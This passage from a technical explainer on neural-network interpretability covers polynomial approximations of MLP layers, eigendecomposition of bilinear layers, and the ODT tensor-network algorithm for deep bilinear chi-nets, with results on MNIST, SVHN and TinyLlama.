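The tensor can therefore show how much each token contributed along each path on that run. It doesn't show why the attention weights had those values, which researchers often want to know.

### Fitting polynomials to a layer

A polynomial can stand in for a layer on many inputs at once, at the price of some error. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, look for the polynomial $g$ that minimises the average squared error

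$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert^2$$

for a network $f$ with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. This lets them work from the weights and these few statistics, so the polynomial can't pick up other quirks of a particular dataset.

The assumption also makes the calculation possible. Each neuron receives a weighted sum $y$ of the inputs, and a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian. To fit a linear function, one needs the covariance between each neuron's output and each input $x_j$, and a result called Stein's lemma reduces it to

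$$\mathrm{Cov}[\sigma(y),x_j]=\mathrm{Cov}[y,x_j]\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y)].$$

For ReLU, the last factor is the probability that the neuron is active. Belrose and Rigg prove a more general theorem that reduces the integrals for quadratics and higher-degree polynomials to integrals over one variable. The method also works for gated layers.

A single ReLU neuron shows what such a fit looks like. If $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is

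$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y)\approx0.20+0.50\,y+0.20\,y^2.$$

The quadratic leaves 3.3% of the variance in the neuron's output unexplained, compared with 26.7% for the best linear function. This accuracy is an average over the assumed input distribution, and the quadratic can be far off for rare inputs. At $y=-5$, which is extremely rare, it gives 2.7, while ReLU gives 0.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network trained on MNIST digits. They modelled the inputs as a mixture of Gaussians, one per digit, and measured the unexplained variance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Between 500 and 1,000 training steps, the linear fit began to worsen sharply, while the quadratic fit stayed about as good as before. They interpreted this as a phase in which the network learned mainly quadratic features. At the end of training,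 the quadratic fit explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs.

Belrose and Rigg found the quadratic only partly in closed form, despite the paper's title. The exact solution for the mixture requires a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries, because an image with 784 pixels has 307,720 products of two pixels. They instead solved the problem for a simpler Gaussian, then improved the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. This optimisation problem is convex, so it has no inferior local minima, and the result should be close to the best quadratic.

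The paper also tests whether the fits found directions that matter to the network. An SVD of the linear fit's coefficients gives ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. Removing four of them from every test image pushed the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits. The accuracy of the linear and quadratic fits fell at almost the same rate as the network's. This agreement is stronger evidence than a small average error, because the altered images differ from those used for the fit. But the test compares only outputs, so it doesn't show that the network calculates anything the way the polynomial does.

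The method has been demonstrated only on small networks with one hidden layer, and Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. A polynomial of degree $n$ needs a tensor whose size grows as the $n$th power of the input dimension, so they consider degree 2 the practical limit for large layers. If the best quadratic fits such a layer badly, the method offers few alternatives.

### Fine-tuning the activation functions away

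Instead of approximating a layer, one can change the network until the approximation is no longer necessary. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and gated layers. Its activation function belongs to the family

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-\beta z}},$$

with $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0$ the function is simply $z/2$, and the gated layer becomes a bilinear layer.

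Pearce and colleagues tried both setting $\beta$ to 0 at once and lowering it gradually during further training. Both versions reached the same loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The text for this further training came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages that differs from the model's original training data.

| Version of TinyLlama | Further training | Validation loss |
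|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.559 |
| Original | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The bilinear versions beat the untouched original only because they had been trained further on the new text. When the original was given the same kind of further training, the bilinear model's loss was 0.06 higher after 500 million tokens, so it gave the correct token about 6% less probability on (geometric) average. The original had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear version was still improving at 500 million. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a later run that lowered $\beta$ over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted model with the same further training.

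The conversion takes little training, since 500 million tokens is about one six-thousandth of the 3 trillion in TinyLlama's original training. But although the loss is similar, Pearce and colleagues warn that the tuning may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, so an explanation of the bilinear model might be wrong about the original. They suggest using the bilinear model as well as studying it, so that the explanation applies to the model people actually run. The model as a whole isn't a tensor network, because its attention layers still use softmax, but each bilinear layer is now a fixed three-index tensor contracted with two copies of its input.

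## How can the weights of a bilinear layer be read?

The three-index tensor of a bilinear layer in TinyLlama has more than eight billion entries, too many to read directly. For any one output, it reduces to a symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors show which input patterns raise or lower that output. In small image classifiers, many of these patterns look like pen strokes or the edges of clothes, and ten per digit are enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. The method's main weakness is that the patterns it produces are always perpendicular, even if the output depends on patterns that overlap.

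### Dropping the activation function

A gated layer without its activation function is a bilinear layer. With $P$ as the output matrix, it computes

$$y=P\big[(Wx)\odot(Vx)\big].$$

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) traces this layer to work by Mnih and Hinton in 2007 and compares it with other kinds of layer in transformers with equal numbers of parameters. At the end of training, the loss on held-out text was 1.648 with bilinear layers, 1.677 with ReLU layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU, the gated layer that TinyLlama uses. Bilinear layers were therefore a serious option before anyone proposed them for interpretability.

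Sharkey (2023) made that proposal in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. Sharkey writes both ReLU and bilinear layers in the form $m(x)\odot(Wx)$, where the vector $m(x)$ multiplies $Wx$ elementwise. In a ReLU layer, each component of $m(x)$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, and in general we can only find out which by running the layer. In a bilinear layer, $m(x)$ is $Vx$, so we can work out from the weights how each part of the input changes $m(x)$.

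A bilinear layer also combines the parts of its input only in pairs. If the input is a sum of features, $x=\sum_i a_id_i$, the output is a sum of terms that each involve two features, or one feature twice. ReLU layers don't have this limit. For three bits, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ gives 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise. No sum of pairwise terms can do this, because a sum that is zero for the other seven inputs is also zero for 111. A three-way AND therefore needs a second bilinear layer. A single bilinear layer is easier to analyze partly because it can compute less.

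Few models in use have bilinear layers, which Belrose and Rigg call an unconventional choice. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants them must train a model from scratch, but TinyLlama was fine-tuned to have them, which took less compute. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to the convolutional networks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

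### The interaction matrix

Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to neuron $a$. The neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs:

$$(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=\sum_{ij}w_{ai}\,v_{aj}\,x_ix_j .$$

The output matrix then adds up the neurons, which gives

$$y_k=\sum_{ij}B_{kij}\,x_ix_j,\qquad B_{kij}=\sum_a P_{ka}\,w_{ai}\,v_{aj}.$$

The tensor $B$ is in CP format with one term per neuron, so the three weight matrices already store it in compressed form.

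We usually want to explain one direction $u$ in the output space, such as the one that determines the score for the digit 5. Contracting $u$ with the first index of $B$ leaves a matrix $Q$, and the output in that direction is $x^\top Qx$.

Part of $Q$ has no effect on the output. The entries $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ both multiply $x_1x_2$, so only their sum matters. More generally, any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part $A$, for which $A^\top=-A$. A number equals its own transpose, so $x^\top Ax=x^\top A^\top x=-x^\top Ax$, which means $x^\top Ax$ is zero. We can therefore replace $Q$ with its symmetric part, the average of $Q$ and its transpose, which is called the interaction matrix.

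Symmetrising also removes an ambiguity, because two symmetric matrices that give the same output for every $x$ must be equal. The interaction matrix therefore stays the same if we swap $w_a$ and $v_a$, double one and halve the other, or renumber the neurons. In this respect it is a better object to study than the small tensors of an MPS, which depend on the gauge.

By the spectral theorem, a real symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output becomes

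$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

Each term is the squared match between the input and only one pattern, multiplied by that pattern's eigenvalue. Keeping the $k$ terms with the largest $|\lambda_i|$ gives the closest rank-$k$ matrix, by the Eckart–Young theorem. This may not give the best approximation on real data, because a pattern with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if no real input resembles it.

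A layer of this form gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output, so it can't respond in proportion to a single feature. Adding constants fixes this, because $(w\cdot x+b)(v\cdot x+c)$ also contains linear terms and a constant. The algebra still applies if we append a 1 to the input vector and treat the constants as extra weights.

### A worked example: the product of two inputs

The simplest bilinear neuron computes $x_1x_2$, with $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$. Its matrix has a single 1 in the top right corner, and symmetrising splits this 1 between two entries:

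$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$, for the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $-\tfrac12$, for the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Writing out the two terms gives

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

For bits, this product is the logical AND:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
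|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An AND-like gate appears in the weights as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size. Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. When both inputs are on, they activate only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. Someone who looked only at that eigenvector would mistake the gate for a kind of OR.

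The same holds for any single neuron. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron's symmetric matrix has rank at most 2. The two eigenvalues are $\tfrac12(w\cdot v\pm|w||v|)$, so one is positive and the other negative unless $w$ and $v$ are parallel.

A single eigenvector can act as an exclusive or (XOR). With eigenvalue 2 and eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the output is $(x_1-x_2)^2$, which is 1 when exactly one bit is on and 0 otherwise. Similarly, an image that overlaps only the positive region or only the negative region of an eigenvector gets a strong response, while an image that overlaps both equally gets none. The overall sign of an eigenvector has no meaning, because squaring removes it.

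### Three starting points

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms, Rigg, Oramas and Sharkey, describes three analyses. The choice among them depends on which features of the layer's input and output are already known.

If we have dictionaries for both sides, for example from sparse autoencoders, we can rewrite the tensor in terms of their items. With input features $d_b$ and $d_c$ and an output direction $u_a$, the new entry is

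$$\tilde B_{abc}=\sum_{kij}u_{ak}\,B_{kij}\,d_{bi}\,d_{cj},$$

which is how strongly the two input features together drive that output. Only features that are active at the same time can interact. If 30 features out of 2,000 are active, for instance, we need to consider only 465 of about two million pairs. The interactions come from the weights, but the features come from an autoencoder trained on data, along with whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Pearce, Dooms and their co-authors use this analysis on language models.

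If we know only the output directions, we can use the eigendecomposition above, which finds the input patterns without any data. The method suits classifiers well because each label has its own output direction.

If we don't already know which outputs are important, a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which Sharkey had suggested earlier, can find them. The version they use merges the two input indices into one, so the tensor becomes an ordinary matrix with a row for each output. The SVD of this matrix gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which we can split into eigenvectors.

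They tried HOSVD on a digit classifier. The most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. The next direction depended on the orientation of the top stroke. Later directions were harder to describe. The researchers found the results no easier to interpret than those from analyzing one digit at a time, but they expect HOSVD to be more useful when there are many more than ten outputs.

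### Strokes, edges and suppressed digits

The same team ran its main experiments on classifiers trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In these classifiers, one matrix turns the 784 pixels into a vector with a few hundred components, a bilinear layer transforms that vector, and a final matrix produces ten scores. Each score is therefore a quadratic function of the pixels. The first matrix lets us convert each eigenvector into an image with positive and negative regions.

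For digits, the top positive eigenvector matched either the whole digit or one characteristic curve. For clothes, it usually responded to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The digit 5 had two strong patterns for its top stroke, at slightly different positions, and two more for its lower part. Its negative patterns matched features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right.

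Interpreting one eigenvector on its own can be misleading. Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The strongest negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 doesn't. They expect the two eigenvectors' contributions to cancel for a 4, much like the two terms of $x_1x_2$.

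The decomposition also explains individual predictions, since each score is a sum of contributions from eigenvectors. In one case from *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, a badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model classified it correctly because the negative patterns lowered the scores of the other digits more. In another case, the model mistook a 2 for a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the leading pattern for 7 better than the curved patterns for 2.

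### How stable and how complete are the patterns?

Patterns reveal little about the task unless they recur from one training run to the next. Across five runs, the top eigenvectors for each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size of the model. When Pearce and colleagues matched each eigenvector with its closest counterpart in another run, the similarity was about 0.9 for the top five or so per digit. The similarity fell to 0.5 to 0.6 between models with 300 components and models with 30, though some of the matching patterns still looked alike.

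An outside group found similar patterns in a slightly different layer. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) restored a mild activation function that damps large values. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear model. But with an activation function, the sum of squares no longer gives the layer's exact output, so these eigenvectors describe what the layer would compute without the activation function.

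Their results also suggest that using a bilinear layer can lower accuracy. On MNIST, all the activation functions they tested scored within 0.2 percentage points of one another. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear model reached 84.6%, compared with 86.2% for their own layer and 86.8% for the best alternative.

Truncation shows how much of the computation the leading patterns capture. An unrestricted quadratic score for one digit would have 307,720 coefficients, but Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, positive and negative ones together, and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. A person could look through all hundred images in a few minutes. The result also addresses the worry about ranking patterns by eigenvalue, because the high-ranked patterns were enough on real digits.

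The patterns can also reveal overfitting. In models trained without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), the eigenvectors have large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise during training removed these weights and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the patterns even cleaner but lowered accuracy somewhat. A model trained with both measures was about as accurate as one trained with neither, but much easier to interpret. Results from regularised models may therefore overstate how readable an ordinary model would be.

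The longer study, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, compared more ways to reduce overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had little effect on the patterns. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels made the patterns smoother but didn't remove the overfitting. It also produced several copies of the same stroke detector at different positions, because an eigenvector is tied to particular pixels and can't detect the same stroke elsewhere in the image. The main text reports that noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in the appendix show an increase.

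We could be imagining the patterns in these pictures, so predictions about the model's behavior are stronger evidence. Pearce, Dooms and their co-authors used the eigenvectors to predict, without running the model, which changes to an image would mislead it. These changes reduced accuracy far more than random rearrangements of the same changes did, which shows that the model depends on the patterns.

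### Recovering a planted rule

The best check is a task with a known answer. In 2023, Stephen Casper published a convolutional network trained to label MNIST images "yes" or "no" by a secret rule, and challenged others to work it out. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, found that the label is "yes" if an image is very similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. They needed the dataset, the activations of 200 neurons, artificial images that strongly excite each neuron, and a picture that Casper had supplied as a hint. Their version of the rule agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels.

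The eigenvector method doesn't work on Casper's network, which has ordinary activation functions. Pearce, Dooms and their co-authors instead trained a new bilinear model to follow the same rule and decomposed the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The corresponding eigenvector resembled the target picture and was enough to perform the task. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation. The method recovered the rule from the weights, without the data or the hint.

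However, this rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well. Let $s$ measure how well an image matches the target picture after subtracting a constant grey. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's label is "no" when $s$ lies between $-17{,}305$ and $-7{,}762$, in their units. This is the same as answering "yes" when

$$(s+12{,}533.5)^2>4{,}771.5^2 .$$

A single squared term and a constant therefore express the rule exactly, so a bilinear layer with added constants can compute it. The model needed the constants because it had to learn a threshold. A rule that doesn't reduce to a few squares would be a harder test. The solution to the challenge was already public, so this was not a blind trial.

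The bilinear model's eigenvector describes the behaviour of Casper's original network well, but not its internal steps. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the original network uses 48 neurons to detect the 1 and another 31 to detect its negative, while the remaining 121 do nothing useful. The bilinear model detects both with the two signs of one pattern.

### Perpendicular by construction

Suppose a layer detects two overlapping strokes and its output is $(a\cdot x)^2+(b\cdot x)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors at an angle of 60 degrees. The eigenvectors point along $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, rather than along $a$ and $b$. An analyst would see the sum and difference of the two strokes, and might not realize that the layer has a separate detector for each.

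No method can recover $a$ and $b$ from this matrix alone, because infinitely many other pairs of vectors give the same sum of squares. One way to choose a pair is to require the vectors to be perpendicular, but more than one perpendicular pair may fit. The perpendicular eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are unique, up to sign, only if the eigenvalues are all different (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025, *Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors*).

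The choice also depends on the scale of the inputs. If we measure $x_1$ in units half as large, its numerical value doubles, and the eigenvectors for the product $x_1x_2$ now give

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac18(2x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac18(2x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The function is the same as before, but the two patterns have changed. This matters for the digit classifiers, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular after the first matrix has transformed the pixels, but not necessarily when viewed as images. If we stretched the output of that matrix in one direction and adjusted the bilinear layer to compensate, the classifier's scores would stay the same but its eigenvectors would change. Decomposing the scores directly in terms of pixels avoids this problem, since the pixels have a fixed scale.

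Even a well-chosen eigenvector may have more than one meaning. Pearce and colleagues noticed that one eigenvector for the digit 1 had a stroke in its positive region and a stroke with a different slant in its negative region. It responds to both because its dot product with the input is squared. They expect this to be more common when inputs are sparse. For example, if every digit filled only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector could hold an unrelated pattern in each quarter without much interference.

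Pearce, Dooms and their co-authors concede that nothing guarantees one meaning per eigenvector, and that perpendicularity may make eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. Their earlier paper suggests studying which eigenvectors tend to be active together, since a feature may be spread over several of them. The later one proposes replacing the eigendecomposition with sparse dictionary learning on the weight tensor, which wouldn't force the patterns to be perpendicular. The squares still add up to exactly the right output, so the objection applies only to treating each square as a separate feature.

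One argument in favour of perpendicular components comes from the way bilinear layers learn. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, consider a layer whose interaction matrix gradually approaches a target matrix. Let $s_i$ be the strength of component $i$ in the target and $c_i$ its current strength in the layer. Under their assumptions,

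$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=-(a_i^2+b_i^2)(c_i-s_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure the layer's weights along that component. No other component appears in the equation, so training adjusts each one separately. They argue that one could therefore remove a component without disturbing the rest.

This derivation assumes that training compares the two matrices directly and that the layer's components already line up with the target's. Pixels in real images are correlated, which can make the learning of one component depend on the others. The components are perpendicular because they come from an SVD, which every matrix has, so the derivation would also apply to the two overlapping strokes. The separately learned components would again be the blend and the contrast. The derivation supports treating eigenvectors as units of learning in an idealised case, but gives no reason to expect each to have a single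 meaning.

Dooms and colleagues drop the requirement of perpendicularity, though in a different setting. They train a bilinear autoencoder on a network's activations instead of decomposing the network's own weights. Each latent is a weighted sum of squares,

$$z_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,(w_j\cdot x)^2,$$

and all the latents draw on one shared set of directions $w_j$, which can overlap. With suitable coefficients, a latent could contain both strokes $a$ and $b$ as they are. A difference of two squares can detect one direction in the absence of another.

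The added freedom makes the individual patterns less reproducible. When Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, but the spaces that the latents spanned together agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. They conclude that it may be more useful to ask which decomposition is easiest to interpret than which one is true. If someone checking another person's explanation finds a different set of latents, that alone is not evidence of a mistake.

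## Does the reading survive when layers are stacked?

With two or more bilinear layers, a score is no longer a quadratic function of the input, so the eigenvectors of one interaction matrix can't explain it. Analysing all the layers together gave a much simpler description of a three-layer classifier of house numbers than analysing each layer separately. However, the first two layers of that classifier did little more than pass on weighted sums. Nobody has shown that the method gives readable results when every layer multiplies features together.

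### How the degree grows

The outputs of a bilinear layer are polynomials of degree 2 in its inputs. A second layer multiplies pairs of those outputs, which gives degree 4. Each further layer doubles the degree, so $L$ layers reach degree $2^L$. For example, two layers can compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ by forming $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in the first layer and multiplying them in the second.

Without added constants, every term has degree exactly $2^L$. A three-layer network could then compute $x_1^8$ but not $x_1$, a serious handicap because real problems often depend on low-degree terms. Appending a 1 to the input makes all degrees up to $2^L$ available, since the network can, for example, multiply $x_1$ by seven 1s to get $x_1$.

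Such a polynomial has too many terms to read one by one. With three layers and an image of 1,024 pixels, the polynomial for each score has about $3\times10^{19}$ coefficients, although the network that computes the scores may have fewer than a million weights.

### A tree with repeated tensors

Stacked bilinear layers, like overlapping convolutions, unfold into a tree that takes the same input several times. In a three-layer network, the top layer takes two copies of the second layer's output, each of which is computed from two copies of the first layer's output, and each of those is computed from two copies of the image. The full network is therefore a binary tree with eight copies of the image at its leaves.

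Dooms and colleagues, in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, call a network built for this kind of analysis a $\chi$-net (chi-net). An embedding matrix turns the input into a hidden vector, $L$ bilinear layers follow, and an unembedding matrix produces the scores. Each layer computes

$$h_{i+1}=(A_ih_i)\odot(B_ih_i),$$

with constants added. Its weights define a three-index tensor, called a core, which takes two copies of $h_i$ and returns $h_{i+1}$.

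The tree is only for analysis, and a computer running the network still evaluates each layer once. With three layers, the tree contains eight embeddings, seven cores and one unembedding, joined by 15 bonds. But all the cores in a layer are the same tensor, so there are only four different bonds to study.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

Looking at one layer at a time can give the wrong idea of what matters. Suppose the embedding computes $h_1=10x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$, and the next layer computes $y=0.01h_1^2+h_2^2$. The layer's eigenvalues, 0.01 and 1, make $h_1$ look negligible, while the embedding's singular values, 10 and 1, make $h_2$ look like the weaker of the two. Combining the two layers gives $y=x_1^2+x_2^2$, so both inputs matter equally.

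Dooms and colleagues avoid this with ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), an algorithm that starts from cores symmetric in their two inputs.

1. **Orthogonalise from the bottom up.** This works as in the canonical form of an MPS. Flatten each core into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, factor it as $RQ$, and keep $Q$, whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. The remainder $R$ goes into the next core twice, once for each copy. In the example, $R$ holds the factors 10 and 1, and the next layer's interaction matrix becomes the identity.
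2. **Diagonalise from the top down.** At each bond, compute a Gram matrix, which holds the dot products between the parts of the network that read the different values of the bond index. At the top it is $U^\top U$, where $U$ is the unembedding after step 1. Below that, with $f$ as the core between bonds $i$ and $i+1$,

$$(G_i)_{jj'}=\sum_{k,l,l'}f_{l,jk}\,(G_{i+1})_{ll'}\,f_{l',j'k}.$$

The eigenvectors of $G_i$ are the directions to study at that bond, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the whole weight tensor across the cut. Truncation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiplies them into the tensors on both sides of the bond, which shrinks the bond.

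In the example, the Gram matrix below the layer is the identity, so the algorithm gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal importance. *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (2018) describes similar steps for ordinary trees. In a $\chi$-net, one calculation per layer covers every copy of that layer, so the running time grows linearly with depth, but with the fourth power of the width.

### What the error bound limits

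Truncation comes with a guarantee. Suppose that at every bond, the dropped singular values account for at most a share

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}$$

of the sum of squared singular values. Then the truncated weight tensor $\chi'$ satisfies $\lVert\chi-\chi'\rVert\le\varepsilon\lVert\chi\rVert$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The denominator is the number of bonds in the tree. For an error of 10%, a three-layer network may lose 0.07% of the sum at each bond, and a ten-layer network only 0.0005%.

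The paper states the condition in terms of the squared norm of the Gram matrix, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. That version is too lenient, because the squares of the singular values determine the error. In a one-layer network whose interaction matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1, dropping the thousand small ones removes only 9% of the sum of fourth powers but 91% of the sum of squares.

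For an ordinary binary tree with $d$ indices, the error of this truncation is at most $\sqrt{2d-3}$ times that of the best tensor with the same bond dimensions, a standard bound given in *Low-rank methods for high-dimensional approximation and model order reduction* (2015). According to *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a collection of open problems, the best general bounds known for trees still come from sequences of SVDs like this one.

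The guarantee concerns the distance between two weight tensors, which can be very different from the distance between the functions they compute. For an input vector $x$ (including the added 1), the outputs can differ by as much as $\lVert\chi-\chi'\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert^{2^L}$. With three layers and an input of norm 10, $\lVert x\rVert^{2^L}$ is 100 million. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

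Two networks' weight tensors can also be far apart when the networks compute the same function. One two-layer network might compute $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and another $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$. These are the same polynomial, but their weight tensors have no non-zero entries in common, even after we make every core symmetric. Averaging over all orders of the inputs would remove the difference. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) explains that this isn't feasible for deep networks, because it would require the full weight tensor and would destroy the tree structure that makes the calculation efficient.

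But this sensitivity is partly an advantage for someone who wants to know how a network works, because the two networks take different intermediate steps and the tree represents those steps.

### Reading house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. They converted the images to greyscale and trained a three-layer $\chi$-net with 256 hidden components, which reached about 85% accuracy on the test images. They could remove about 70% of the bond dimensions without lowering the accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop.

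ODT was compared with the SVD of each core on its own. The effective dimension counts how many directions matter at a bond. It equals $n$ for $n$ equally strong directions and is close to 1 when a single direction dominates.

| Bond | Each core separately | Whole network (ODT) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to first layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| First to second layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Second to third layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
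| Third layer to scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Taken separately, none of the cores looks simple. The whole network does, because later layers ignore most of what earlier ones could provide. (Part of the improvement in the last row is automatic, since ten scores can't depend on more than ten directions.)

Interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the norm of the first two cores. Multiplying a feature by a constant only rescales it, so these two layers mostly summed features from the layer below. The third core was denser and combined many features.

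This made it possible to draw pictures again. For each digit, Dooms and colleagues took the main eigenvectors of the third core and traced them back to the pixels, using only the linear part of the first two layers. The top eigenvector usually looked like a typical example of the digit, and the second like its most prominent stroke. One negative pattern for the digit 5 was a stroke that would close its top part and make it look like a 9. In one image, a 3 resembled a 9, and the strongest contribution favoured 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to just below the score for 3.

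The pictures leave out whatever the first two layers multiply together. A direct test would be to delete those products and measure the accuracy of what remains, but Dooms and colleagues don't report one.

### Why the early layers look linear

The dataset is probably the main reason. A linear model reaches only 23% on SVHN, so some multiplication is essential. But a $\chi$-net with a single layer reaches 83.8%, and two more layers add just 1.6 percentage points. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear model with half as many components and got 83% to 85%. One round of multiplication is enough for nearly all of the task, so a network gains little accuracy from using three. Dooms and colleagues also trained with input noise and strong weight decay, which may have further discouraged complicated interactions.

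The way ODT measures importance also contributes. In a three-layer network, for example, the first two layers might only pass on weighted sums of pixels, while the third adds up the squares of 14 equally strong sums. Each input to the third layer depends on four copies of the image. To pass on a weighted sum, the network takes the pixels from one copy and the constant from the other three, averaged over the four choices. The constant therefore gets three quarters of the weight at the lowest bonds, however many image patterns the network uses.

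A common definition of effective dimension is $1/\sum_ip_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of direction $i$ in the sum of squared singular values. For this imaginary network, it gives 1.8, 3.7 and 14 at the first three bonds, close to the measured 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3. So the measured 2.1 doesn't mean that two image patterns are enough. Dooms and colleagues also calculated the effective dimension without the constant and found about 14 at every layer, which they think reflects the dataset. This is the fairer number to compare with the 83 to 229 from separate cores, and it is still much smaller.

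The 90% figure also depends on the units. If we rescale the pixels so their values are ten times larger, the same function needs linear weights ten times smaller and product weights a hundred times smaller. The linear weights would then make up more of the norm. The products could therefore matter more on real images than their 10% share of the norm suggests.

### When every layer multiplies

Parity is a harder test. If we write eight bits as $+1$ and $-1$, their parity is the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_8$, which needs all three layers. The first layer can form four products of two bits, the second combines these into two products of four bits, and the third multiplies those two together, all without using the constant.

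ODT would still find small bonds in this network, with effective dimensions of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from bottom to top. But an analyst couldn't trace a pattern back through the linear part of each layer, because the layers have no linear part. The eight directions at the lowest bond are also equally strong, so their eigenvectors aren't unique, and the algorithm could return eight mixtures of the bits instead of the bits. The analyst would have to find a better basis and then follow the products from layer to layer.

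A low effective dimension thus limits how much there is to interpret, but doesn't make it easy to interpret. Dooms and colleagues similarly expect deeper models to be harder to interpret, because they may contain complex interactions that span several layers.

### Accuracy against ReLU networks

The abstract of their paper says that $\chi$-nets "retain equal accuracy" compared with ordinary networks. Its own results on SVHN show a consistent gap:

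| Layers | $\chi$-net | ReLU network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

A $\chi$-net needs four layers to nearly match a ReLU network with two. The appendix also reports that ReLU networks benefited from longer training, while $\chi$-nets sometimes didn't.

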